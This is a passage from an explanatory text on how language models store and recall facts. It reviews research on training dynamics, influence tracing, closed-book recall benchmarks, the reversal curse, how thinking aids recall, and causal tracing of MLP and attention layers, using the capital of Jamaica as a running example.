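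In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for similar changes in a full-sized model. They examined 40 copies of OLMo-7B, saved after between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens of training, and the finished model, which had read about 2.7 trillion. They tested each copy on 160 real facts, including 19 capitals, and traced which attention heads and MLP layers contributed to each token. Accuracy first reached 80 per cent after about 104 billion tokens for questions about places and similar categories, and after about 293 billion for questions whose answer was a person's name.

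The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Most of the early ones contributed throughout the sentence, and many that became active later contributed only to certain relations or facts. The fact-specific heads changed the most. Their overlap between the last saved copy and the finished model was only 0.2 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign that heads often change roles, but almost 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two models.

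The MLP layers looked much steadier than the heads, and most kept a general role, but the contrast is weaker than it seems. Each MLP layer counted as one component, so thousands of its units could change function without affecting the result. The researchers also set a much higher threshold for MLPs than for heads, and they acknowledge that both choices could make the MLPs appear more general than they are.

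### Which documents made the model say "Kingston"?

If every reading leaves a small change in the weights, it should be possible to work backwards from an answer to the documents behind it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tried this with a model of 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training text. (The lead author is Tyler Chang. Hoyeon Chang led the OLMo experiment.)

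Their method, TrackStar, starts from the gradient, the list of changes that one training step would make to the weights. It computes one gradient for a training passage and another for the prompt with its answer. After several corrections, it scales both to the same length and takes their dot product:

influence = g(passage) · g(prompt and answer)

A high score means that training on the passage would move the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the answer. To check the scores, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a high-scoring passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

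Passages selected by TrackStar raised the probability by 2.11 percentage points on average. Passages from a standard keyword search raised it by only 0.83 points, although the keyword search was much better at finding text that stated the fact. Its top ten results included such a passage for 84.5 per cent of facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those selected by TrackStar raised it by 0.90 points.

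Many of the influential passages only made the answer more plausible. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name. Other passages only mentioned the answer, which could make the model more likely to produce it in general. A few had no visible connection, including a podcast announcement that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

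A page that says Kingston is the capital of Jamaica is therefore evidence that the model's answer is right, but not that the model learned it from that page. Cricket reports and shipping news that mention Kingston and Jamaica together could also have contributed. Because the training data contains so many such pages, removing any one of them would probably not change the answer. Similarly, when a model recalls an answer and then names a source, that source may support the answer without being where the model learned it.

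TrackStar is also likely to be least reliable for facts as common as this one. Chang and colleagues found that a smaller share of influential passages stated the fact when it was among the most frequent. They suggest one reason is that a model may learn such facts so early that their gradients are very small by the end of training. Their check is also limited because it measures the effect of training on a passage once more. Finding out directly what would have happened without the passage would require retraining the model. Influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and were trained on more text, so the mismatch may be smaller in today's largest models.

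### From small models to frontier models

The result about wording seems likely to carry over to models outside these experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group confirmed their findings on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion weights. The result should matter mainly for obscure facts, because the web repeats well-known ones in many forms. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, might show a model the capital of the United States a million times. Jamaica's capital may appear far less often, but it should still appear well over 1,000 times, the number of exposures in their experiments. The figure of 2 bits per weight is less certain to carry over, since it depends on how often each fact appears and what surrounds it, and developers of closed models rarely disclose either.

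Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight more recent open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings. The models could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce answers more than their ability to recognise them. When the researchers replaced an answer with a new one, the models produced the new one but accepted both as correct. A model that learned from old books that Jamaica's capital was "Spanish Town", and from later ones that it was "Kingston", might likewise answer "Kingston" but accept both.

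Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same order of learning in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, whose training they couldn't control. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, assuming that the web covers share prices most and lottery numbers least. For older or less widely covered events, the models often failed at both tasks or could only recognise the right answer. They did well at both tasks for recent, widely covered events, but never fully did so for lottery numbers. This matches the controlled experiments, but nobody outside the companies knows how often each number appeared in training, so the results can't show how many times a frontier model needs to read a fact to learn it.

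## Closed-book questions: facts a model holds but cannot produce

A closed-book question asks for a fact without supplying any text that contains it. The fill-in-the-blank test by Petroni and colleagues was an early example. It had one sentence pattern for each relation, so if a model failed on "Dante was born in ____", the test did not try "Dante's birthplace is ____". In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang and colleagues searched for better patterns and combined several of them. This raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 31.1 to 39.6 per cent without changing the weights.

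A wrong answer therefore shows only that the model failed to produce the fact from one prompt. In the associative-memory theory, the vector built from the prompt may be too far from the stored key, or another value may score higher, as Havana did when the Jamaica fact was stored at half strength. Most tests also count only the model's top answer. If "Kingston" ranks second, the result is the same as if the weights held nothing about Jamaica's capital.

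### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and Yona designed their benchmark, WikiProfile, around facts instead of single questions. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model's weights hold the fact, which Calderon and Yona call encoding. The first gives the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has the model continue it. The second gives it the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name. These passages are typically about 100 words long and recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared during training.

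Four more questions, asked without the passage, test what the paper calls knowledge. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band he helped to form. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other sounds more like something a person would ask. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected eight answers to each question. Another language model graded the answers, and each question received a score:

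g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The score leaves out partly correct answers and refusals. A model passes a question if g is above 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known if it passes all four knowledge questions. The researchers also repeated the knowledge questions with thinking, where the model generates text before its final answer. They always measured encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts.

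These tests sort facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three models.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | yes | no, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
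| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly, and 11 to 12 per cent even with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85 to 23 per cent, while the share of facts encoded but not directly recalled rose to 40 per cent. Recall failures therefore made up a larger share of the bigger models' errors.

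Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six questions, independently of the others. It would count as encoding 99 per cent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66 per cent (0.9⁴), even though all the questions were equally hard. The real effect is probably smaller, because models tend to pass or fail questions about the same fact together. A more cautious estimate uses only the direct questions. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two for 17.1 per cent of the facts it had encoded.

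### Could the passage give the answer away?

If a model can guess the answer to an encoding question from the passage, a correct answer doesn't show that it has stored the fact. Suppose a passage describes a reggae singer and breaks off at "grew up in". A model might continue with "Kingston" because many reggae singers come from there, without having stored anything about this singer.

To exclude items that could be answered by guessing, Calderon and Yona used passages that did not contain the answer and had a language model reject any that made it too easy to guess. For example, the model would reject a passage that gave the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz and stopped just before "Iran". But this filter relies on one model's judgement of what another could guess. A stronger control, which Calderon and Yona do not describe, would use passages about events after a model's training data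 ends, where every correct completion would have to be a guess.

The results suggest that guessing from the passages has limits. Gemma3-1B, the smallest model, received the same passages and encoded only about 14 per cent of the facts, so a weak model can't guess many facts from the passages alone. A model with more general knowledge would guess better, however. Whether a fact was encoded also predicted success on questions without a passage. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of the facts not encoded. We would expect this if the encoding questions detect storage, but facts that are easy to guess with a passage may also be easier to guess without one.

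The figure of 95 to 98 per cent is therefore more likely too high than too low. It also applies only to facts in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data.

### Rare facts

Calderon and Yona used visits to a Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how well known its facts are. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular facts and 63.3 per cent of the encoded rare ones. Requiring a model to pass all four questions magnifies small differences, but the other leading models showed the same pattern.

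In the biography experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models could recite facts they had read in only one wording but rarely recalled them when asked a question. A rare fact probably appears in few wordings during training, so a model may still produce it when continuing the original passage, even if it can't when asked a short question.

The exact wording of the short questions mattered less. Calderon and Yona made 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones, and found no significant difference in overall success rates. A model could still have failed on different facts under each wording.

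### The reversal curse

Whether a model can recall a fact can also depend on the order in which the training text states it. Berglund and colleagues named this effect in *The Reversal Curse* (2024). They trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and then asked, "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?" The models failed, though a person who had learned the statement would find the question trivial. They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the difficulty was with recalling it from the weights.

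The simple associative memory has the same limitation. Suppose it stores Hawthorne as the key k and the title as the value v, in the matrix v kᵀ. If a prompt supplies a vector q for the title, the output is

(v kᵀ) q = v (k · q)

This is still the vector for the title, multiplied by a number. The matrix can't return Hawthorne unless training also stores a second pair with the title as the key. Storing that pair doesn't improve next-word prediction if the name always comes before the title. Jamaica's capital is unlikely to cause this problem, because "Kingston is the capital of Jamaica" and "the capital of Jamaica is Kingston" are both common.

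On WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74 per cent of the facts it had encoded, compared with 82.9 per cent for the direct ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, however, the reverse ones were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and Yona conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

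Multiple-choice questions can't quite show this, because they give the model the missing name. When the options include "Love and Money", a model can go from the band to its bassist, which is the order it learned, and check whether the result matches the name in the question. It needs no link from Paterson to the band. A model may also be able to rule out some options from the wording of the question. One wrong option here is Friends Again, but according to the question, Paterson formed the band with former members of Friends Again. The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the weights hold the fact in some form, and weaker evidence that they link the names in both directions.

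### Recognising an answer

Direct questions also show a difference between producing an answer and checking one, which Davidson and colleagues call the generation-verification gap. When they asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it got half of them right. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones.

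These percentages are not directly comparable, because random guessing would get half the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. The gap is still useful in practice, for example when two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if GPT-5.4 checked both claims, it would accept only the right one 70 per cent of the time and only the wrong one 2.4 per cent of the time. Otherwise it would accept both or neither.

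Recognition can also fail when a false answer is closely connected with the question. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a particular position on the American singles chart in a given week. Models were worse at rejecting a wrong song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. This suggests that a model may accept an answer because it associates the answer strongly with the question, even if it doesn't hold the exact fact.

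### Facts that depend on the language

A model may also recall a fact in one language but not in another. For *ECLeKTic* (2025), Goldman and colleagues wrote questions about Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated the questions into the other 11. Models that could answer a question in the article's language often failed in the others.

A fact that a model can recall in one language but not another still counts as encoded in its weights, because the model can produce it in at least one setting. Translating a question changes its tokens and sometimes the spelling of the subject's name. If the early layers don't convert the two versions into nearly the same vector, the translated question won't match the key that training created. So an English test could count a fact as missing when the model can recall it in Korean. Capital cities are a poor test for this,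 because the training text probably gives them in every major language.

### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking helps in mathematics because it lets a model write down intermediate steps. It is less clear why it should help with a question such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?", which needs only one fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off.

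They generated 100 answers to each question and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k in all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Its advantage often grew with more attempts. If thinking only made likely answers more likely, the advantage should have shrunk, because a model without thinking would eventually produce those answers too. Thinking helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

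Calderon and Yona found another sign that thinking does more than give a model extra chances. In models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts, whereas random variety would have made them less consistent. Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only prompted to reason, became less consistent. Thinking also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. Calderon and Yona compare the effect of thinking to how people resolve a tip-of-the-tongue state.

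Part of the benefit of thinking does not depend on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult questions, accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent with the filler. On EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length must have helped. A likely explanation is that every filler token passes through all the layers, which gives the model more positions at which to compute intermediate results. Later positions can then read these results through the attention heads. On SimpleQA-Verified, the gains stopped growing at about 2,000 filler tokens and then shrank.

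The content of the thinking also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had recalled while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. The model answered better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. In the example about Nepal, the model without thinking wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". When given its own recalled list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra as the tenth. Each recalled fact becomes part of the prompt and can help the model recall the next, so thinking combines recall from the weights with retrieval from text.

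Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in pass@k to these related facts. For a single attempt, filler seems to account for more of the improvement. Ordinary thinking scored 27.9 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions, only slightly more than filler. These scores come from a separate analysis in the same paper, so the comparison is approximate.

Related facts help less when they are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts in the thinking were true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Some of this difference probably arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared several attempts at the same question. They didn't insert false facts themselves, so something else could have caused both the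 false fact and the wrong answer.

Models trained to think don't necessarily think in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that prompting such models to think step by step could improve their answers to factual questions, although they need no such prompt for mathematics. More thinking doesn't always help. When Davidson and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on questions about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, accuracy hardly changed. The models may not have stored many of these numbers, and related facts offer few clues to a winning lottery number.

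### Training a model to recall

Thinking takes extra computation for every question. Reinforcement learning can instead change the weights so that a model recalls more facts directly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. For each training question, the model generated several short answers without reasoning, and a second model marked them right or wrong. Training then made the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

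The researchers removed any test question that asked about a fact in the training questions. Even so, training raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent for Llama, from 22.8 to 36.9 for OLMo and from 21.4 to 34.1 for Qwen. The training couldn't have taught the models the tested facts directly, so it must have helped them make better use of what they already held.

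Reinforcement learning could also have taught the models what form of answer the grader wanted, or how to guess better. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers should teach the form too, but it raised accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in two of the models and slightly lowered it in the third. The gains from reinforcement learning also carried over to most other question sets. Learning the form is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gains, but better guessing could still account for part of them.

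To see which facts became easier to recall, Yang and colleagues generated 128 answers to each test question before training. Among questions where the model's top answer had been wrong, the trained model answered about 52 per cent correctly if the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the 128 attempts. It answered 6 to 13 per cent correctly if the right answer had never appeared. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent has about a 28 per cent chance of never appearing in 128 attempts, so the model may already have been able to produce some of these answers before training, but only rarely.

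After training, the models also did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly caught up. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, instead of adding new ones.

The most useful training questions were those the model had seemed unable to answer, with no right answer in 128 attempts. Training on these alone produced about 83 per cent of the full gain. Over many rounds of training, the model occasionally answered one correctly, and the reward then made that answer more likely.

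This depends on the model producing the right answer at least sometimes. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the three models started at 3.6 to 5.4 per cent and showed no meaningful improvement. The weights may have lacked the facts, or they may have held them too weakly for the models to produce them during training. Other researchers look for such facts in a model's internal states, which doesn't require the model to produce an answer.

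## Intervention experiments: which layers a fact passes through

To find out which layers take part in recalling a fact, researchers change some of the model's internal vectors during a forward pass and measure the effect on its answer. The model's answers alone can show that its weights hold the fact, but not which layers were involved in recalling it.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method that many later studies have adapted. The paper applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, using 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly. Causal tracing runs the model three times on each prompt.

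The clean run is an ordinary forward pass. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". The researchers save the vector, or state, at every token position after every layer. Across clean runs, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent.

The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", before the first layer. The other words stay intact, so the model still has the question but loses much of the information about its subject. The average probability of the right answer fell to 8.47 per cent.

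The last run starts with the same noise, but at one position and one layer the researchers replace the damaged state with the one they saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state must carry information that leads to the answer. Two differences measure this, where P is the probability of the right answer:

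total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one state restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state had a large effect at the last position in the last layers, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from there. It also had a large effect at the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 gave an indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total.

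Meng and colleagues then restored only what the MLP layers or the attention layers had added to a state. Restoring one layer's addition made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, peaking at about 8 points. These figures can't be added up as shares of the total, because information restored at the subject later passes through the attention layers that carry it to the end of the prompt. The location is also approximate, since the MLP peak at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network.

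A further test checked whether the MLP layers at the subject were necessary. The researchers restored a state at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring a low-layer state now had little effect, while restoring a higher-layer state worked almost as well as before. The low-layer state therefore leads to the right answer only if the MLP layers above it can process it. The pattern did not appear when the researchers held the attention outputs fixed instead.

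Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network receive a vector that identifies the subject and add facts about it, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt. This is the associative memory described earlier, with the subject as the key. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any given fact.

Some prompts did not fit the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive states were at "Windows" instead of "Player". In another case, the model's correct answer that a person played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing" in the prompt, so it may not have depended on any stored fact about that person.

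### Attention knockout

Causal tracing finds states that are enough to restore an answer, but it does not directly show when information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested this with attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so the researchers set the last position's attention to chosen earlier tokens to zero and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They did this in several neighbouring layers at once because information blocked at one layer could still get through at another.

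The experiments used GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, with about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject. Agarwal found the same order by swapping vectors between prompts.

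The researchers decoded the subject's vector at that point to see what it contained, using the table that normally turns the model's final vector into scores for every token. The highest-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They also measured what share of the top 50 tokens for each subject appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This share rose through the layers to almost half. Before the first layer, the average of the subject's token vectors gave 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J.

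Most of this enrichment came from the early MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, removing what ten of them added to the subject's vector reduced the share by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for attention layers. This supports the combination of theories suggested earlier, in which the early MLP layers store the attributes.

In the last step, the model picks out one attribute of the subject. Geva and colleagues decoded what each attention layer added to the last position. For 68.2 per cent of the prompts, the top token in at least one layer's addition was the model's final answer. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2 per cent. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens decoded from the subject's vector, so the attention layers were not simply copying the most prominent token from it.

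### From "Jamaica" to "Kingston"

On this account, recall for "The capital of Jamaica is" would begin at "Jamaica", where the early MLP layers add information connected with the country, such as its language, its location and Kingston. Meanwhile, attention heads at "is" collect information from "capital of", so the vector there represents a question about a capital. In the upper layers, heads at "is" read from the enriched vector at "Jamaica" and add Kingston to the running total.

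If "Jamaica" is a single token, it is a less suitable subject for causal tracing than "Space Needle". The noise then damages only one vector, so restoring that vector before the first layer undoes all the damage and brings back the model's original prediction, even if the vector contains nothing about Kingston yet. With a longer name, restoring the last token's vector before the first layer leaves the noise on the other tokens, so a strong effect from restoring it at a later layer is more informative.

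*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* gives a different account of how models recall capitals. The paper tests a component by replacing its output with the average of that output over prompts about various countries, which removes the country's identity without adding noise. Once attention heads in GPT-2 small have moved the country's name to the last position, the MLP at layer 10 shifts the vector there towards the capital. In this account, most of the step from Jamaica to Kingston would happen at "is".

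The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Geva and colleagues counted an MLP layer as extracting the answer only if the answer was the top token in that layer's output, which happened at the last position for 31.3 per cent of prompts. The layer 10 MLP in GPT-2 small would not count, because its output, decoded alone, gives almost no probability to either the country or the capital. It affects the answer only when added to the running total, where it lowers the country's score relative to the capital's. The 31.3 per cent figure may therefore understate how often late MLP layers help produce an answer. A model could also use both mechanisms, since attention produced no visible extraction in almost a third of the prompts.

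### Other architectures

Meng and colleagues repeated their tracing on GPT-J and on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and found a similar pattern. Attention in the first layers had a clearer effect at the subject than it did in GPT-2 XL, and they suggested that attention weights might store more of the facts in these models.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token had the strongest effect. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a strong effect, and in several of them it had a stronger effect than restoring the MLP layers. The DeepSeek models were small Qwen and Llama models trained further on the output of the much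 larger DeepSeek-R1. The one based on Llama behaved like Llama, so the results do not show how DeepSeek's own large models recall facts.

The tests also gave conflicting results. When Choe and colleagues restored a state but held the most influential attention layers at their corrupted values, the indirect effect in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights fell by only 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when they did the same to the MLP layers. They argue that information can take another path around a blocked attention layer, and they rely more on a knockout test that removes a layer's output completely. In that test, removing early attention sharply reduced the number of subject-related words in the decoded vector. However, the test measures how much related vocabulary remains and does not check whether the model still answers correctly.

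Another possible explanation for all three results is that early attention prepares a clear representation of the subject, which the MLP layers then use as a key. Restoring the attention output would bring back the key, and blocking the MLP layers would make it useless. Blocking attention would matter little once a clean state at the subject already contained the key. If so, early attention would be essential for recall in Qwen without storing most of the facts. Choe and colleagues checked whether the length of subject names, the size of the MLP layers, the number and type of attention heads, or the vocabulary explained the difference, but none did.

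*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one, and found the familiar pattern. Early MLP layers at the subject and late attention layers at the answer mattered most, although the early effect was weaker than in ordinary language models.

Causal tracing has a further difficulty in models with selectable MLP blocks, such as gpt-oss-120b, because noise on the subject could change which blocks the selector chooses as well as what they compute. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to these models. It measures how much restoring a component brings back the model's preference for the right answer over a specific wrong one.

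### Facts that depend on a date

In the examples so far, each subject and relation has had one right answer. A model that has learned both Spanish Town and Kingston as capitals of Jamaica must also use the date to choose between them. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied this with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using facts for which each model correctly gave different answers for at least two different years.

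Attention knockout showed that the year affects the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, information about the year moves to the subject's tokens, and the result later moves from there to the last position. From the middle layers onwards, information about the year also moves directly to the last position.

To examine the path through the subject, Niwa and colleagues replaced the subject's vector in a prompt about one year with its vector from the same prompt about another year. This raised the score of the answer for the year the vector came from, lowered the score of the answer for the prompt's own year, and hardly changed the scores for other years. A general "2010" component, calculated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. The vector for Ronaldo had therefore become specific to Ronaldo in the year given in its original prompt.

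On the direct path, the year favours an answer only after late MLP layers at the last position have processed it. Transferring only the signal that the last position receives from the year closed 37 to 49 per cent of the gap between the scores for the two years. The transfer closed almost none of the gap when the researchers prevented the MLP layers from responding.

The two paths work largely in parallel. When the researchers let the model use only one path at a time, the separate effects added up to nearly the effect of using both. Either path alone helped on 73 to 82 per cent of the prompts where at least one did. The balance depended on the relation. The path through the subject provided 64 to 75 per cent of the combined effect for political and other offices, compared with 20 to 46 per cent for sports teams.

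A prompt such as "In 1860, Jamaica's capital was" could use both paths, although the experiments only covered the years 2010 to 2020. In "Jamaica's capital in 1860 was", the date comes after "Jamaica", so the vector at "Jamaica" can't contain information about it, and the model can't use the path through the subject. Niwa and colleagues tested only English prompts with the year first, and could not easily reverse the order without making the sentences unnatural.

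### Spoken questions

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 further trained on speech. With written prompts, the traces looked almost the same as in the original Llama 2. With spoken versions of the prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, though still visible around the subject.

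The model had answered these spoken questions correctly, so a weak trace does not mean it failed to recall the fact. The trace may be weak because a spoken name spans many short audio tokens, so restoring the state at one of them repairs only a small part of the damage. Modica and colleagues note that noise or errors in matching the audio to the text could also have affected the results. They tested only one speech model, using computer-generated voices.

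### What restoring an answer proves

Causal tracing depends on how researchers damage the prompt. Meng and colleagues added noise three times the normal variation between token vectors. With much smaller noise, the answer barely changed, so there was little to restore. Their results were similar when they also added noise to the token after the subject, but large random noise may still produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

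An alternative to adding noise is to swap in the subject of another real prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) directly compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise on "Jamaica" can remove everything about the word, including the fact that it names a country. Replacing it with "Cuba" keeps what the two countries have in common, so the test mainly detects what makes the model answer "Kingston" instead of "Havana". Agarwal and Niwa and colleagues both found important information at the subject's position using swaps, so that finding does not depend on noise.

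A small drop in the correct answer's score after removing a layer doesn't prove that the layer was unimportant, because other layers can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another often increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. For middle layers, these two changes made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score.

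*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this apparent repair is already present in the undamaged model. Some components constantly counteract others, and when one of those others is removed, some of the counteraction goes with it. The paper's main evidence comes from a task that involves identifying which person a sentence refers to, so how much of the repair this explains could be different for facts.

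Restoring and blocking can also each miss components that the other would find. If either of two components can supply "Kingston", blocking one leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring one could bring it back. If the model needs both, blocking one would damage the answer, but restoring only one might do nothing. This happened with MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, where restoring one layer's output had almost no effect but restoring ten layers' outputs had a noticeable one.

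Nearly all these experiments used facts that the models recalled correctly, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the weights hold a fact but the model fails to produce it. Calderon and Yona found that such failures are common.

The hardest step is inferring that a layer stores a fact from the finding that restoring a state there restores the answer. A state at "Jamaica" could bring back "Kingston" by identifying the country, with later layers supplying the capital. Blocking the MLP layers shows that the answer depends on their computation, but they could be recognising the name instead of adding facts about it. The decoded vectors make storage in the early MLP layers more likely, because words related to the subject appear there and mostly disappear when those layers are blocked. But decoding is only approximate, especially in early layers. Changing the weights is a more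 direct test, which Meng and colleagues tried next. However, Geva and colleagues point out that Hase and others could also change facts by editing layers where tracing had not located them.

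## Reverse-engineering: the neurons, heads and features behind one answer

Intervention experiments narrow recall down to ranges of layers, but each layer contains thousands of units. In reverse-engineering, researchers try to work out what individual units compute, ideally until a person could follow the whole calculation from "Jamaica" to "Kingston". So far, they have worked out parts of the calculation for a few simple kinds of fact, mostly in small models.

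### Keys that match patterns

We can write the formula for an MLP layer as a sum over its hidden units, usually called neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ g(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is the key of neuron i and vᵢ is its value, as in the associative memory described earlier. The formula alone doesn't show what the keys and values of a trained model stand for.

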